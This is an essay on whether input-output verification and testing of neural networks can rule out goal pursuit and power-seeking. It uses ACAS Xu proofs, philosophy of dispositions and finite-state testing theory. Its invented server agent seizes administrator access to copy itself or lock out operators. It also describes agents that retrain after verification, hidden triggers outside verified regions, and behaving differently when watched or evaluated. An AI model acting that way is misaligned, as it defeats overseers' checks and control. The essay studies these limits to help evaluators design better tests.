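# Can goal pursuit and power-seeking be specified by inputs and outputs?

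## Policies, environments and specifications

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely written requirement. Engineers have long applied it to computer chips and software, and a growing research field now applies it to neural networks, the trained functions that most current AI systems are built on. Its results usually have the form "for every input in this region, the output stays in that set". Much of the worry about advanced AI is about systems that pursue goals their operators did not choose, or that gather access and resources beyond what their task needs. These tendencies are dispositions, which are properties defined by how a system would behave under conditions that may never occur. It is not obvious that any set of proofs about inputs and outputs could rule out such a disposition. Stating the problem exactly requires terms from verification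 and from the theory of decision-making.

### Networks and regions

A trained neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list, computed layer by layer. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write the step from one layer to the next as V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i), where V_{i−1} holds the values of the previous layer, W_i is a table of weights and B_i is a list of offsets. Training sets the weights and offsets. ReLU replaces every negative number with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. A network with one input x and two hidden nodes can compute max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x. Bigger networks chain many such steps.

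Let f be a network, X a set of inputs and Y a set of outputs. A region specification requires f(x) to lie in Y for every x in X. The verified region is the set of inputs for which someone has proved this requirement. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues give a slightly more general form, in which P(x) implies Q(x, y) for every input x and its output y = f(x). The requirement on the output can then depend on the input.

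Some useful requirements compare two runs of a network. A bank might want a loan-approval network to be monotonic, so that raising an applicant's income, with all else equal, never turns an approval into a rejection. A verifier can treat this as an ordinary region specification for two copies of the network side by side, a technique that Katz and colleagues used for a related property. VNN-LIB, the standard language for writing such requirements, now supports such comparisons directly. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) is based on the principle that a query should constrain the mathematical function a network represents, whatever the internal details of the file that stores it, although the new version also lets a query refer to the values of hidden layers.

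X is easy to write down when the inputs are a few measured quantities, but much harder when they are images. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues wanted to prove that a driving network developed by Audi never suggests steering hard left when the road in the camera image bends hard right. The steering condition is a simple inequality on the output, but there is no practical way to express the bend as constraints on pixels. They therefore trained a second network to recognise right-hand bends and used its output to define X. As a result, the proof doesn't cover any bend that the second network misses.

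### An example from aviation

The most studied region specifications concern an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system tells an aircraft whether and how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its designers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Forty-five small networks, totaling under three megabytes, could replace the table.

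Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time left before the two aircraft could be at the same altitude. It has five inputs, six hidden layers with 300 ReLU nodes in total, and five outputs. Each output is the score for one advisory: clear of conflict (no turn), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

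Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. The one they labelled φ3 covers an intruder that is straight ahead and coming closer. Its region X is a five-dimensional box:

| Input | Range in φ3 |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to own heading | −0.06 to 0.06 radians (0 is dead ahead) |
| Intruder's heading, relative to own heading | at least 3.10 radians (about 3.14 is exactly opposite) |
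| Own speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second |

The set Y contains every list of five scores in which "clear of conflict" is not the lowest. So φ3 requires the network to output a turn for every input in the box.

### Proof and testing

A test checks the network's output on one input. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered that insufficient for the networks, because the inputs vary continuously and any finite sample can miss faults between its points.

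A verifier searches for an input in X whose output lies outside Y, treating the network's equations as further constraints on the search. Any such input is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network. If the verifier shows that no such input exists, the specification holds for every input in X, including those that are never tested.

An exhaustive search of a continuous region is possible because ReLU is simple. Each node either passes its value on or returns 0. Once the state of every node is fixed, the network is a linear function, which standard methods can check. But 300 nodes have 2^300 combinations of states, and Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every instance. Their solver, Reluplex, avoids checking many of these combinations separately by splitting a node into its two cases only when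 necessary. For φ3 it needed 52,080 splits and just under eight hours of computing to prove the property on 42 networks. (The definition of φ3 leaves out three networks, for encounters in which the previous advisory was clear of conflict and the aircraft are at least 60 seconds from sharing an altitude.) Another property, φ8, was false. It restricts the advice that may follow a "weak left" when vertical separation is large, and Reluplex found an input on which the network broke the rule and disagreed with the original table.

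Verifiers are now far faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools each settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 specifications and refuting 47. In the same competition, one tool proved 18 specifications for an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

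Many verifiers that produce such proofs treat the network as if it used exact real numbers, but computers round. Ladner and colleagues note that an input very close to the boundary of a property can pass or fail depending on the software that runs the network. Verifiers also have bugs. In the competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Neither problem matters much here, because the difficulty about goals and power would remain even if every proof were perfect.

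A black-box check uses only a system's inputs and outputs, while a white-box check can also use its parameters. Testing is black-box. Reluplex-style verification is white-box because the solver needs the network's weights, but the statement it proves is only about inputs and outputs. Two networks that compute the same function therefore satisfy exactly the same region specifications, even if their internals differ.

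### Adding an environment

φ3 does not cover what happens after the order to turn. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, describe it as an open-loop property, one that involves a single execution of the network. At the speeds in the table above, two aircraft flying almost head-on close at more than 1,900 feet per second and meet within about a second. A strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by only some 20 feet in that time. If the two are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet of each other even if the network satisfies φ3, and that counts as a near mid-air collision. Avoiding it would require an earlier order to turn. When Bak and Tran analysed the full loop of network and aircraft, they found collisions, even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory and an intruder that only flies straight.

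Seshia and colleagues describe a typical verification problem as having three ingredients: the system, a model of its environment, and a property that the two must satisfy together. A region specification has no place for the second. The usual way to supply it, when a system acts repeatedly, is a Markov decision process. This kind of environment model consists of

- a set of states the world can be in,
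- a set of actions the agent can take,
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so earlier history matters only if the state records it. In Bak and Tran's model of the collision problem, the state includes the positions and velocities of both aircraft, the actions are the five advisories, and each transition moves the aircraft forward by one second. The state must also include the previous advisory, because it determines which of the 45 networks runs next. The model's transitions are deterministic, which is the special case where one next state has probability 1.

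A policy is the rule by which a system chooses an action, given what it has observed. The 45 networks together make up a policy. When a policy runs in an environment, it produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on. Collisions are features of trajectories, as are most of the things people care about in an autonomous system, such as finishing a task or staying under an operator's control.

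Goals enter through a reward function R, a numerical score for states or actions. The value of a trajectory, with scores on states, is the sum

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later reward counts. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value; with γ = 0.99, for about 90%. A policy is optimal for R in a given environment if no other policy has a higher expected value there.

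The designers of ACAS X, the family to which ACAS Xu belongs, began with a goal. They set up a decision process that penalised collisions and, less heavily, needless alerts, then computed a policy that performed well by that standard. The table stored this policy, and the networks compressed the table. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) presents two open-source systems developed in the same way, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, and stresses that a safety guarantee has to include the dynamics of the aircraft. The purpose of these policies is known because their designers wrote the reward function first. With a large trained model, researchers can often examine the policy but are unsure what goal, if any, it pursues.

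### The question

Suppose that a system's possible observations and actions are known, and that each input-output constraint covers a set of inputs that someone can write down in advance. Given a goal G, is there a finite list C of these constraints such that, for every policy π, π satisfies C if and only if π does not pursue G? The same question can be asked about power-seeking, which means choosing actions that lead to more power. Researchers define and measure both goal pursuit and power in several competing ways, and the answer may depend on the definition.

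Both halves of "if and only if" matter. If some policy satisfies C but still pursues G, passing the check gives false assurance. If some policy fails C without pursuing G, the check rejects systems that are harmless in this respect. Either half is easy to achieve alone, since an empty list never rejects anything, and a list that requires inaction on every possible input would stop a system from pursuing almost any goal, including its intended one.

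### The server agent

The server agent, an invented example, is a program with a task to carry out on an organisation's server. At the state Start, it reads the server load x, a number between 0 and 1, and then requests one of two accounts. The ordinary account takes one step to obtain. The administrator account takes two extra steps of waiting but gives the agent more options.

| State | Possible next states |
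|---|---|
| Start | Ordinary account (one step) or administrator account (two extra waiting steps) |
| Ordinary account | Done, Off |
| Administrator account | Done, Off, Copy, Lock |
| Done, Off, Copy, Lock | None: each is permanent |

In Done, the task is complete, and in Off, the agent is no longer running. In Copy, the agent has copied itself elsewhere. In Lock, it has locked the operators out.

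Policy A always requests the ordinary account. Policy B requests the administrator account when x exceeds 0.9 and the ordinary account otherwise. The region specification requires the agent to request the ordinary account for every x from 0 to 0.8. Both policies satisfy it, so the verified region runs up to 0.8 for each. They also agree between 0.8 and 0.9, where nobody has proved anything, and differ only above 0.9. The example includes no reward function. Policy B may request more access because an overloaded server needs repairs that only an administrator can make, or because the administrator account leads to Copy and Lock.

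## What it means to call goal pursuit a disposition

If the server load never exceeds 0.9, policies A and B leave identical records, but they still differ in what they would do above that load. Philosophers call this kind of difference dispositional. Their standard example is a glass, which can be fragile even if nobody ever hits it.

### The conditional analysis and its failures

On the simplest account, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. More generally, an object is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way if it underwent the stimulus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed this simple conditional analysis. A region specification has much the same form. The collision-avoidance property φ3 amounts to one conditional for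 every point in a box of inputs, stating that the network would order a turn if it received that input.

In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin published a counterexample in which a dead wire is connected to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor touches it. The wire is dead, but it would conduct electricity if touched. In reverse, the device makes a live wire go dead when touched. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, accepted the refutation and pointed out that the reverse device could simply be a fast circuit breaker. A disposition is "finkish" if the condition that should reveal it would remove it.

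A mask prevents a disposition from showing without removing it. For example, a fragile glass wrapped in thick packing wouldn't break if struck, even though the packing hasn't changed the glass.

The server agent can run into both. A supervisor program would be a fink if it replaced policy B with policy A the moment the load passed 0.9. The agent as installed is disposed to request the administrator account under heavy load, but it never would, because by then it would be running policy A. If the server instead refused every administrator request, policy B would still ask but never get the account, so the refusal would mask its disposition to obtain it. For a verifier, the worst case is a disposition that appears only when its trigger does. An agent might start with policy A, satisfy the region specification for every load from 0 to 1, and then retrain itself into policy B under heavy load.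 The proof would be correct for the network the verifier examined, but the agent would now be running a different one.

Lewis repaired the analysis by defining a disposition in terms of a cause inside the object. An object has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property that would join with the stimulus to cause the response, provided the object kept that property for long enough after the stimulus. The property must also be everything the object itself contributes to that cause. Lewis imagined a sorcerer who will cast a protective spell on a glass the instant anyone strikes it. Until then, the glass is an exact duplicate of the others from the same production line, so Lewis concluded that it is just as fragile as they are. By the same reasoning, policy B keeps its disposition under the supervisor program.

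This repair doesn't handle masks, because the packed glass keeps its molecular structure when struck and still doesn't break. Lewis suspected that the remaining disagreement was about book-keeping. One can say that the glass is disposed to break when struck and that the packing masks this disposition, or that the glass is disposed to break when struck without packing. Other philosophers extend the second description to finks and keep the simple analysis. The choice matters more for an AI system than for a glass, since someone may later remove the mask. An operator who blocks an agent's administrator requests would want to know whether the agent is still trying.

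David Manley and Ryan Wasserman abandoned the single conditional and proposed that an object is disposed to respond to a stimulus if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the fully specific cases in which the stimulus occurs. This allows for the occasional fink or mask, and for one glass to be more fragile than another. But there are infinitely many specific cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the difficulty of finding a non-arbitrary way to compare the sizes of infinite sets of them. If someone reports that an AI system misbehaves in 2% of scenarios, that figure likewise depends on which scenarios they chose to count.

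### Dispositions with many tracks

A fragile glass may break when it is twisted or shaken, not only when it is struck. In 1949, Ryle drew attention to dispositions that show themselves in indefinitely many ways, which philosophers now call multi-track dispositions. Electric charge is a clear example. An electron is disposed to experience a different force at each distance from a given charge, so the list of conditionals is infinite. An infinite list isn't a problem in itself, because Coulomb's law gives all the conditionals in one line, much as a few inequalities give all the points in φ3's box.

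Goals have no such formula, and an old argument holds that they couldn't have one. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, credits it to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. In Block's version, someone who wants an ice cream cone will take the one on offer only if he knows that it is ice cream and not a tube of axle grease. He must also not want something else more, such as to avoid owing a favour. How a person acts on a desire depends on their beliefs and other desires, so nobody can list the behaviour that goes with the desire alone.

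Suppose that the server agent's policy B requests administrator access in order to copy itself. If an engineer rewired the server so that the ordinary account led to Copy and the administrator account didn't, an agent with that goal would switch accounts if its information was accurate, but not if it was out of date. A fixed list of forbidden requests therefore can't identify the goal, because the requests an agent makes in pursuing it depend on how the server is wired and what information the agent has.

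Ryle also held that calling glass brittle only states that it breaks easily and doesn't name a cause. Lewis held that glass is brittle only if something internal to it would cause it to break. Much of the argument about goals repeats this disagreement.

### Purpose as a pattern of behaviour

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to study purpose by considering only an object's outputs and how these relate to its inputs, leaving aside the object's structure. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, because its movement has no final condition, even though that movement is orderly and the clock was designed for a purpose.

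They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, and relied on the more exact idea of negative feedback. The torpedo uses signals from its target to measure how far off course it is and to reduce the error. Relying on feedback is hard to reconcile with a method that ignores structure, and Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, class the 1943 paper among the mechanistic accounts of goals. They also report the philosopher Israel Scheffler's objection that people have searched for the Holy Grail, which doesn't exist and so can't send signals.

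Later writers, such as Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, moved the emphasis to persistence, the tendency to return to a course towards the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity, the tendency to find such a course from many starting points. Lee and McShea's torpedo is persistent because it resumes the chase after a pod of whales draws it off course, and plastic because it finds the ship whether it is launched from the south or the west. Both features come in degrees. Lee and McShea measure persistence by how much more likely than chance an object is to move towards the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity by how much longer its path is than that of a perfectly directed object. They applied the measures to bacteria swimming towards a chemical and to a person following a heat gradient.

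We can't determine persistence or plasticity from a region specification for the server agent, because the agent's only input is the load. We would need to know whether an agent that the server has refused asks again, looks for another user's password, or settles for the ordinary account, and whether it would still end up in Copy from a different starting state. To find out, we need an environment in which things can go wrong for the agent, and a record of what it does next.

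The two features are also too common to define a goal. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom whichever way someone pushes it and wherever they release it. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, follows a series of attempts to exclude such cases:

- Nagel required that independent variables govern the system. Bedau replies with a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature, which meets the requirement and has no more of a goal than any other pendulum.
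- A stricter version requires two independent restoring forces. A steel pendulum with a magnet beneath it has both gravity and magnetism to pull it back.
- A version that requires the forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum. But it also excludes the kidneys and muscles that keep the water content of a mammal's blood near 90%, a standard example of a goal-directed system.

Bedau blames the attempt to describe goals without reference to value. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, instead ask for more structure in the behaviour: the system must initiate an action in relation to a goal, adjust it along the way, and end it for a reason connected with the goal, either by succeeding or by coherently giving up. Lee and McShea compare systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and set no score above which a system counts as goal-directed.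 That is a reasonable way to study bacteria, but a specification that forbids the pursuit of a goal needs a line between systems that pursue it and systems that don't.

### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, used predictability to decide which systems have beliefs and desires. One can predict what an alarm clock will do from the physics of its parts (the physical stance) or, more easily, by assuming that it will work as designed (the design stance). To take the intentional stance is to treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, one might predict that a chess computer won't take a knight because it can see that doing so would lose its rook. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way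 really has beliefs and desires, and that no discovery about its internals could overturn that.

Dennett did not think such attributions were arbitrary. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he describes patterns in human affairs that persist while "absorbing physical perturbations and variations". This is close to persistence in the earlier sense. If someone misses a bus, the prediction that they will get home for dinner can still be right, even though a prediction of every step on the way would be wrong.

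Dennett was willing to apply the stance very widely, to thermostats and even to lightning, which an electrician told him always wants the best way to ground. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests restricting it to cases where no single mechanism explains the behaviour. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells, and no single physiological explanation covers just those behaviours. Describing them by their goal brings together facts that a mechanical description would leave scattered. One mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so talk of what it wants adds nothing.

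By this standard, policy B has no goal worth mentioning, because comparing the load with 0.9 explains all its choices. A large network that obtained administrator access by different means on many servers would have one. Researchers have since used the same comparison between explanations to develop numerical measures of goal-directedness.

### Block's lookup table

Block argued that no pattern of behaviour, however complete, is enough for intelligence. He was criticising an improved form of the Turing test, the test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person or machine. In the improved form, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those no judge happens to make.

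He then described a machine with that capacity. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party's replies make sense. The list is enormous but finite, because a person can type only so many strings in an hour. When the judge types an opening remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second line. After the judge's next remark, it keeps only the conversations that begin with all three lines and prints the fourth line of one of them, and it can continue this way for the hour. In Block's words, the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and any clever pun it makes came from one of the programmers.

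Block considered the objection that nobody could build such a machine. He roughly estimated the number of conversations at 10^1500, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that a claim about what intelligence is must hold for every possible machine, including those that physics forbids. The definition could instead require the system to avoid this combinatorial explosion, but that is a condition on how the system works, and Block took it as a concession that internal processing matters.

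In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), Shieber grants that a memorising machine is logically possible but argues that a short conversation could expose any real one. He puts the information capacity of the universe at 10^120 bits and generously rounds it up to 10^200. The storage such a machine needs grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so even 10^200 bits would cover only about log₂ 10^200 ≈ 670 bits of English, which is around 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. A judge can also check that a system's ability is general by sampling conversations at random. If it gives sensible replies in more than three quarters of 1,000 samples, the chance that it could do so in fewer than half of all possible conversations is about 1 in 10^27. Shieber returned to the physical argument in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014)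 and shortened his estimate of how long a test such a machine could pass.

This is a good answer to the worry that a conversational system might be a giant table, but it helps less with goals. Shieber's sampling argument supports conclusions about what a system does in a large share of cases, and a policy that requested the administrator account at one load in a trillion would almost certainly pass such a test. Physics rules out the table, but a compact mechanism could still have any goal or none.

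### The same dispute in AI alignment

AI alignment researchers have argued over whether to define goal-directedness by behaviour or by internal cognition. Some who favour behaviour reason that the concept is meant to help people judge whether a system would be dangerous or useful, and that both depend on what the system does. They conclude that two systems that act alike in every possible environment should count as equally goal-directed, even if one is a lookup table. Researchers can still examine a system's internals, but as evidence of how it would behave.

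Critics compare goals to anger. Knowing that someone is angry helps to predict a punch, but people can be angry without punching, and boxers can punch without anger. Anger is a state that causes behaviour, so defining it by punches would confuse the cause with one of its effects. The critics also doubt that infinite lookup tables should guide thinking about finite machines. They prefer examples such as AlphaGo, a program that chooses Go moves by searching through possible continuations. One of its neural networks can play well without search. It would be hard to tell the network from the full program by their moves, but knowing which is playing helps to predict its moves in unfamiliar positions.

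The behavioural side can reply that if the two players would choose differently in some position, their behaviour does differ, and nobody has yet tested them in that position. The two sides disagree little in practice, since both expect to need white-box evidence about real systems. The behavioural definition seems better for judging danger, because a lookup table that locked the operators out would do as much damage as an agent that wanted to. But applying it requires knowing a system's complete behaviour, which nobody does.

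That knowledge is harder to get because an agent may consider effects several steps ahead. Almost every alignment text covered in *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* connects goal-directedness with the timescale over which a system considers the effects of its actions. The server agent, for example, might be willing to wait two extra steps for an account with more options. We can't tell from a single request whether the agent considered those later options.

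### Two claims about goal pursuit

Both sides of the dispute can accept that goal pursuit depends on behaviour in unobserved conditions. If this were the only difficulty, proof might overcome it, but someone would first have to write down the relevant conditions, including changes to the environment and the agent's responses over time.

*Goal pursuit may depend on more than behaviour.* Block argued that intelligence does, but it is less clear that goal pursuit does. If it does, two systems could give the same output for every possible input even though only one pursues G. No list of region specifications, even an infinite one, could then accept the harmless system and reject the one that pursues G.

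## What finite tests and verified regions leave open

Testing the server agent at twenty loads, or proving how it behaves up to a load of 0.8, doesn't by itself show what it does at 0.95. A proof of this is useful, even though the point may seem obvious, because it shows which assumption the conclusion depends on, and that assumption sometimes fails.

### The agreement argument

Let S be the set of tested or verified inputs, and suppose it leaves out at least one possible input. For any policy π that passes, define a policy π′ that chooses the same action as π on every input in S but a different action on some input outside S. Every test or proof about S gives the same result for both policies, because they act identically there. If the pursuit of a goal G depends on what a policy does outside S, no requirement on its behavior on S can separate the policies that pursue G from those that don't.

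The argument works only if π′ is a policy that the system could actually have. In a neural network, very little is needed. Suppose that the server agent's network gives each account a score, and that the agent requests the account with the higher score, or the ordinary account if they tie. Under policy A, the ordinary account scores 1 and the administrator account scores 0 at every load. One additional hidden node can change the administrator score to

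1000 × ReLU(x − 0.899).

This is 0 for loads up to 0.899, 1 at 0.9, and greater than 1 above that, so the network now follows policy B. Its scores in the verified region are exactly the same as before, so even a comparison of scores as well as choices would find no difference there.

A single test can be enough if the policy is known to belong to a narrow class. Suppose an engineer knew that the agent requested the administrator account exactly when the load exceeded some threshold, but didn't know the threshold. If the agent requested the ordinary account at a load of 1, the highest possible, the engineer could conclude that it never requests the administrator account. That conclusion depends on the assumption about the class as well as the test, and nobody has a comparable assumption they can rely on for a large trained network.

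### What random tests can establish

The agreement argument still applies to random testing, but random testing can quantify the remaining risk. If the load x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, policy B requests the administrator account in one run out of ten on average. The probability that it does so at least once in 20 independent runs is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, which leaves a 12% chance that all 20 runs look like policy A. If the agent switched accounts at a load of 0.999 instead of 0.9, 20 runs would have only about a 2% chance of revealing the switch.

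A proof can make the tests more efficient. The verified region runs up to 0.8, so loads in that range don't need testing. If the tester draws all 20 loads from between 0.8 and 1, policy B requests the administrator account about half the time, and the chance of never seeing a request falls to about one in a million.

More generally, if a system fails with probability p on each run, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, because a system that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. A failure rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 failures in a million runs. The tester would need about three million tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below about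 one in a million.

The calculation also requires the test inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Tests on an ordinary week's loads reveal little about a week when the server is overloaded.

### Systems with memory

So far, the server agent has responded only to the current load. Suppose it also keeps a counter of requests, follows policy A for the first 10,000, and then asks for the administrator account every time. Tests that stop within those 10,000 requests won't show the change. A proof that covers every load won't show it either, unless the verified region also includes every value of the counter.

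The standard model of such systems is the finite-state machine, which has a finite number of internal states. Its current state and latest input together determine its output and next state. In 1956, Edward Moore proved that no finite set of experiments can single out one machine among all possible machines. Others would always have given the same results, although some further experiment would tell them apart. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains that the transitions an experimenter has recorded may be the complete rule of a small machine or part of the rule of a larger one. An experimenter can therefore establish a minimum number of states but not a maximum, because for an experiment of any length, there is a machine with a counter that runs longer.

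The situation changes if the tester knows a limit on the number of states. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, gave a method for comparing a known machine that has n states with an unknown one that has at most m, where m is at least n:

1. List input sequences that together take the known machine through every one of its transitions.
2. Find a set of sequences that distinguishes its states, so that for any two states, at least one sequence in the set produces different outputs.
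3. After each sequence from step 1, enter every possible string of up to m − n further inputs, including the empty string, and then each sequence from step 2.

Chow proved that if the two machines give the same outputs in all of these finitely many tests, they give the same outputs for every input sequence of any length. The proof assumes that both machines accept the same inputs and start from a fixed state, and that neither has redundant or unreachable states.

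Chow used the method to check software designs against informal specifications, so the unknown machine was the correct design. He worked through three examples by hand, each time assuming that the correct design had no more states than the one he was checking.

| Design | States | Inputs | Test sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics command language | 7 | 18 | About 400 |
| Process-control module | 5 | 4 | 48 |
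| Telephone-switching module, simplified | 11 | 5 | 135 |

In the process-control module, he found an error that testing every transition, or even every pair of consecutive transitions, could have missed.

The limit m can't come from the tests, and Chow left it to human judgment. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, explain that without a limit, even a very long test might never reach the faulty part of the machine. A higher limit requires many more tests, because each extra state adds one more input to the longest strings in step 3. With four possible inputs, allowing for ten extra states multiplies the number of tests by more than a million. The number grows this quickly because the tester has to allow for a machine whose hidden behaviour begins only after one exact sequence of inputs, as with a combination lock.

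Real computers have limited memory, so they are finite-state machines. But as Peleska (2008) points out in a tutorial on testing, the number of states that hardware allows is far too large for any practical test of this kind. A single kilobyte of memory can be in 2^8192 states, or about 10^2466.

Lee and Yannakakis also assume that the machine under test doesn't change during the experiment. An agent that retrains itself would violate this assumption, unless the tester counts the agent's weights as part of its state and allows for all the extra states. Chow's method also requires a way to return the machine to its starting state before each sequence, which is difficult if an agent has saved notes somewhere the tester doesn't know about.

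Most machines are easier to test than a combination lock. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Automata, experiments with*, no algorithm can identify every machine when the number of states is unknown, but experiments can identify a large share of them. This is somewhat reassuring for accidental faults, but less so if someone has built in a trigger or an agent has a reason to behave differently when nobody is checking.

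Current language models based on the transformer, the standard architecture, are simpler in one respect, because the text they read and write determines their internal state. *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* shows that two different sequences of internal states in these models can't produce the same sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Such a model therefore can't keep a hidden counter. This helps only an observer who sees all the text, including any instructions from the provider and any files that the agent reads back later.

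### The complete table

If a model's memory is its text, and the text has a maximum length, the model has a finite number of possible inputs. The agreement argument requires an input outside S, so it doesn't apply if S contains every possible input. A complete table of inputs and outputs (or of output probabilities, if the model chooses at random) would determine everything the model would do in any environment, including in conditions that never occur.

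Nobody could fill in such a table by testing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^1000, or about 10^4699, inputs of 1,000 tokens, and many current models accept much longer inputs. Block estimated only 10^1500 conversations for his lookup table.

A white-box proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. The network for policy B gives the administrator account a score of 1000 × ReLU(x − 0.899), where x is the load. If x lies between 0 and 0.8, then x − 0.899 lies between −0.899 and −0.099. ReLU turns every number in that range into 0, so the administrator account scores 0 and the agent requests the ordinary account, which scores 1. For loads between 0 and 1, the same method shows only that the administrator score lies between 0 and 101. Because that range includes scores above 1, it doesn't rule out a request for the administrator account, and a single test at x = 1 confirms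 that the agent makes one there.

Verifiers apply this method, called interval bound propagation, to much larger networks. The ranges become less accurate with each layer, so more exact tools split the problem into cases. The amount of computation depends on the network and the property being checked much more than on the number of inputs. For a language model, the greater difficulties are the size of the network and specifying precisely which texts are relevant and which replies are acceptable.

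Even complete knowledge of a policy doesn't guarantee that a list of region specifications can separate good policies from bad ones. Suppose operators watch a server when the load is low but not when it is high. One agent always requests the ordinary account. Another always requests the administrator account, openly, because its task requires it. A third requests the ordinary account when the operators are watching and the administrator account when they aren't. Suppose only the third is pursuing G. A list of region specifications gives the acceptable requests at each load. If it accepts both harmless agents, it must allow the ordinary account at low load and the administrator account at high load, so it also accepts the third agent. A constraint that compares two runs can reject the third agent by requiring the same request at both loads. Verifiers can check such a constraint, just as they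 can check that a loan-approval network is monotonic, but someone has to realise that the comparison matters.

### Tests that a system can recognise

A system may also behave differently because something in its input indicates that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks whether tests can make a system's alignment identifiable, meaning that the observations determine it uniquely. He represents each possibility as a hypothesis about how the system behaves in every interaction, and his theorem has three assumptions:

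- The evaluator observes only a finite set of interaction histories.
- The possible hypotheses include some in which behaviour depends on a signal correlated with evaluation, such as the wording of a prompt.
- Two hypotheses predict the same behaviour in all the tested histories but different behaviour elsewhere.

No test within that evaluation can therefore distinguish the two hypotheses. The probability of any test record depends on what the evaluator enters, what signal the system receives and how the system responds in the tested histories, and these are all the same under both hypotheses.

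The assumption about two hypotheses is nearly the same as the conclusion, and the proof would still work if neither policy used the signal. The theorem is essentially the agreement argument, extended to systems with memory and randomness. The signal matters in practice because it explains why more tests of the same kind may not help. If the existing tests all contain the same cue, the new ones will too.

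A simulation in the paper illustrates this. An agent crosses a grid that contains deadly lava and a bridge. Visible guardrails always surround the bridge during evaluation, but only half the time in deployment. One policy always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 evaluation runs, the careful policy failed 0.009% of the time and the conditional policy 0.008%. In deployment, the careful policy failed 0.024% of the time and the conditional policy 48.381%. That many independent runs would normally bound the failure rate very tightly, but the bound did not apply to deployment because the evaluation runs came from a different distribution.

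Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can change between evaluation and deployment. Let R be the situation, with evaluation and deployment equally likely, and let Z be everything the system observes. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much Z reveals about R, and the limit is

V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R)),

where V is the largest difference between evaluation and deployment in the probability of any set of actions. The reasoning is that the system's action can depend on R only through Z, so the action can't carry more information about R than Z does. If Z reveals nothing, behaviour is the same in both situations. In the units of this formula, knowing for certain which situation it is amounts to about 0.69. An information value of 0.005 still allows the probability of a harmful action to rise by ten percentage points. To keep the possible rise below 0.1 points, Z must carry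 less than a millionth of the information needed for certainty.

That is very hard to achieve, particularly for an agent that works for a long time and sees many details of its surroundings. But the formula also suggests that evaluators can limit how much of a conditional policy's behavior stays hidden by making tests closely resemble real use, even if nobody knows what cue the policy responds to.

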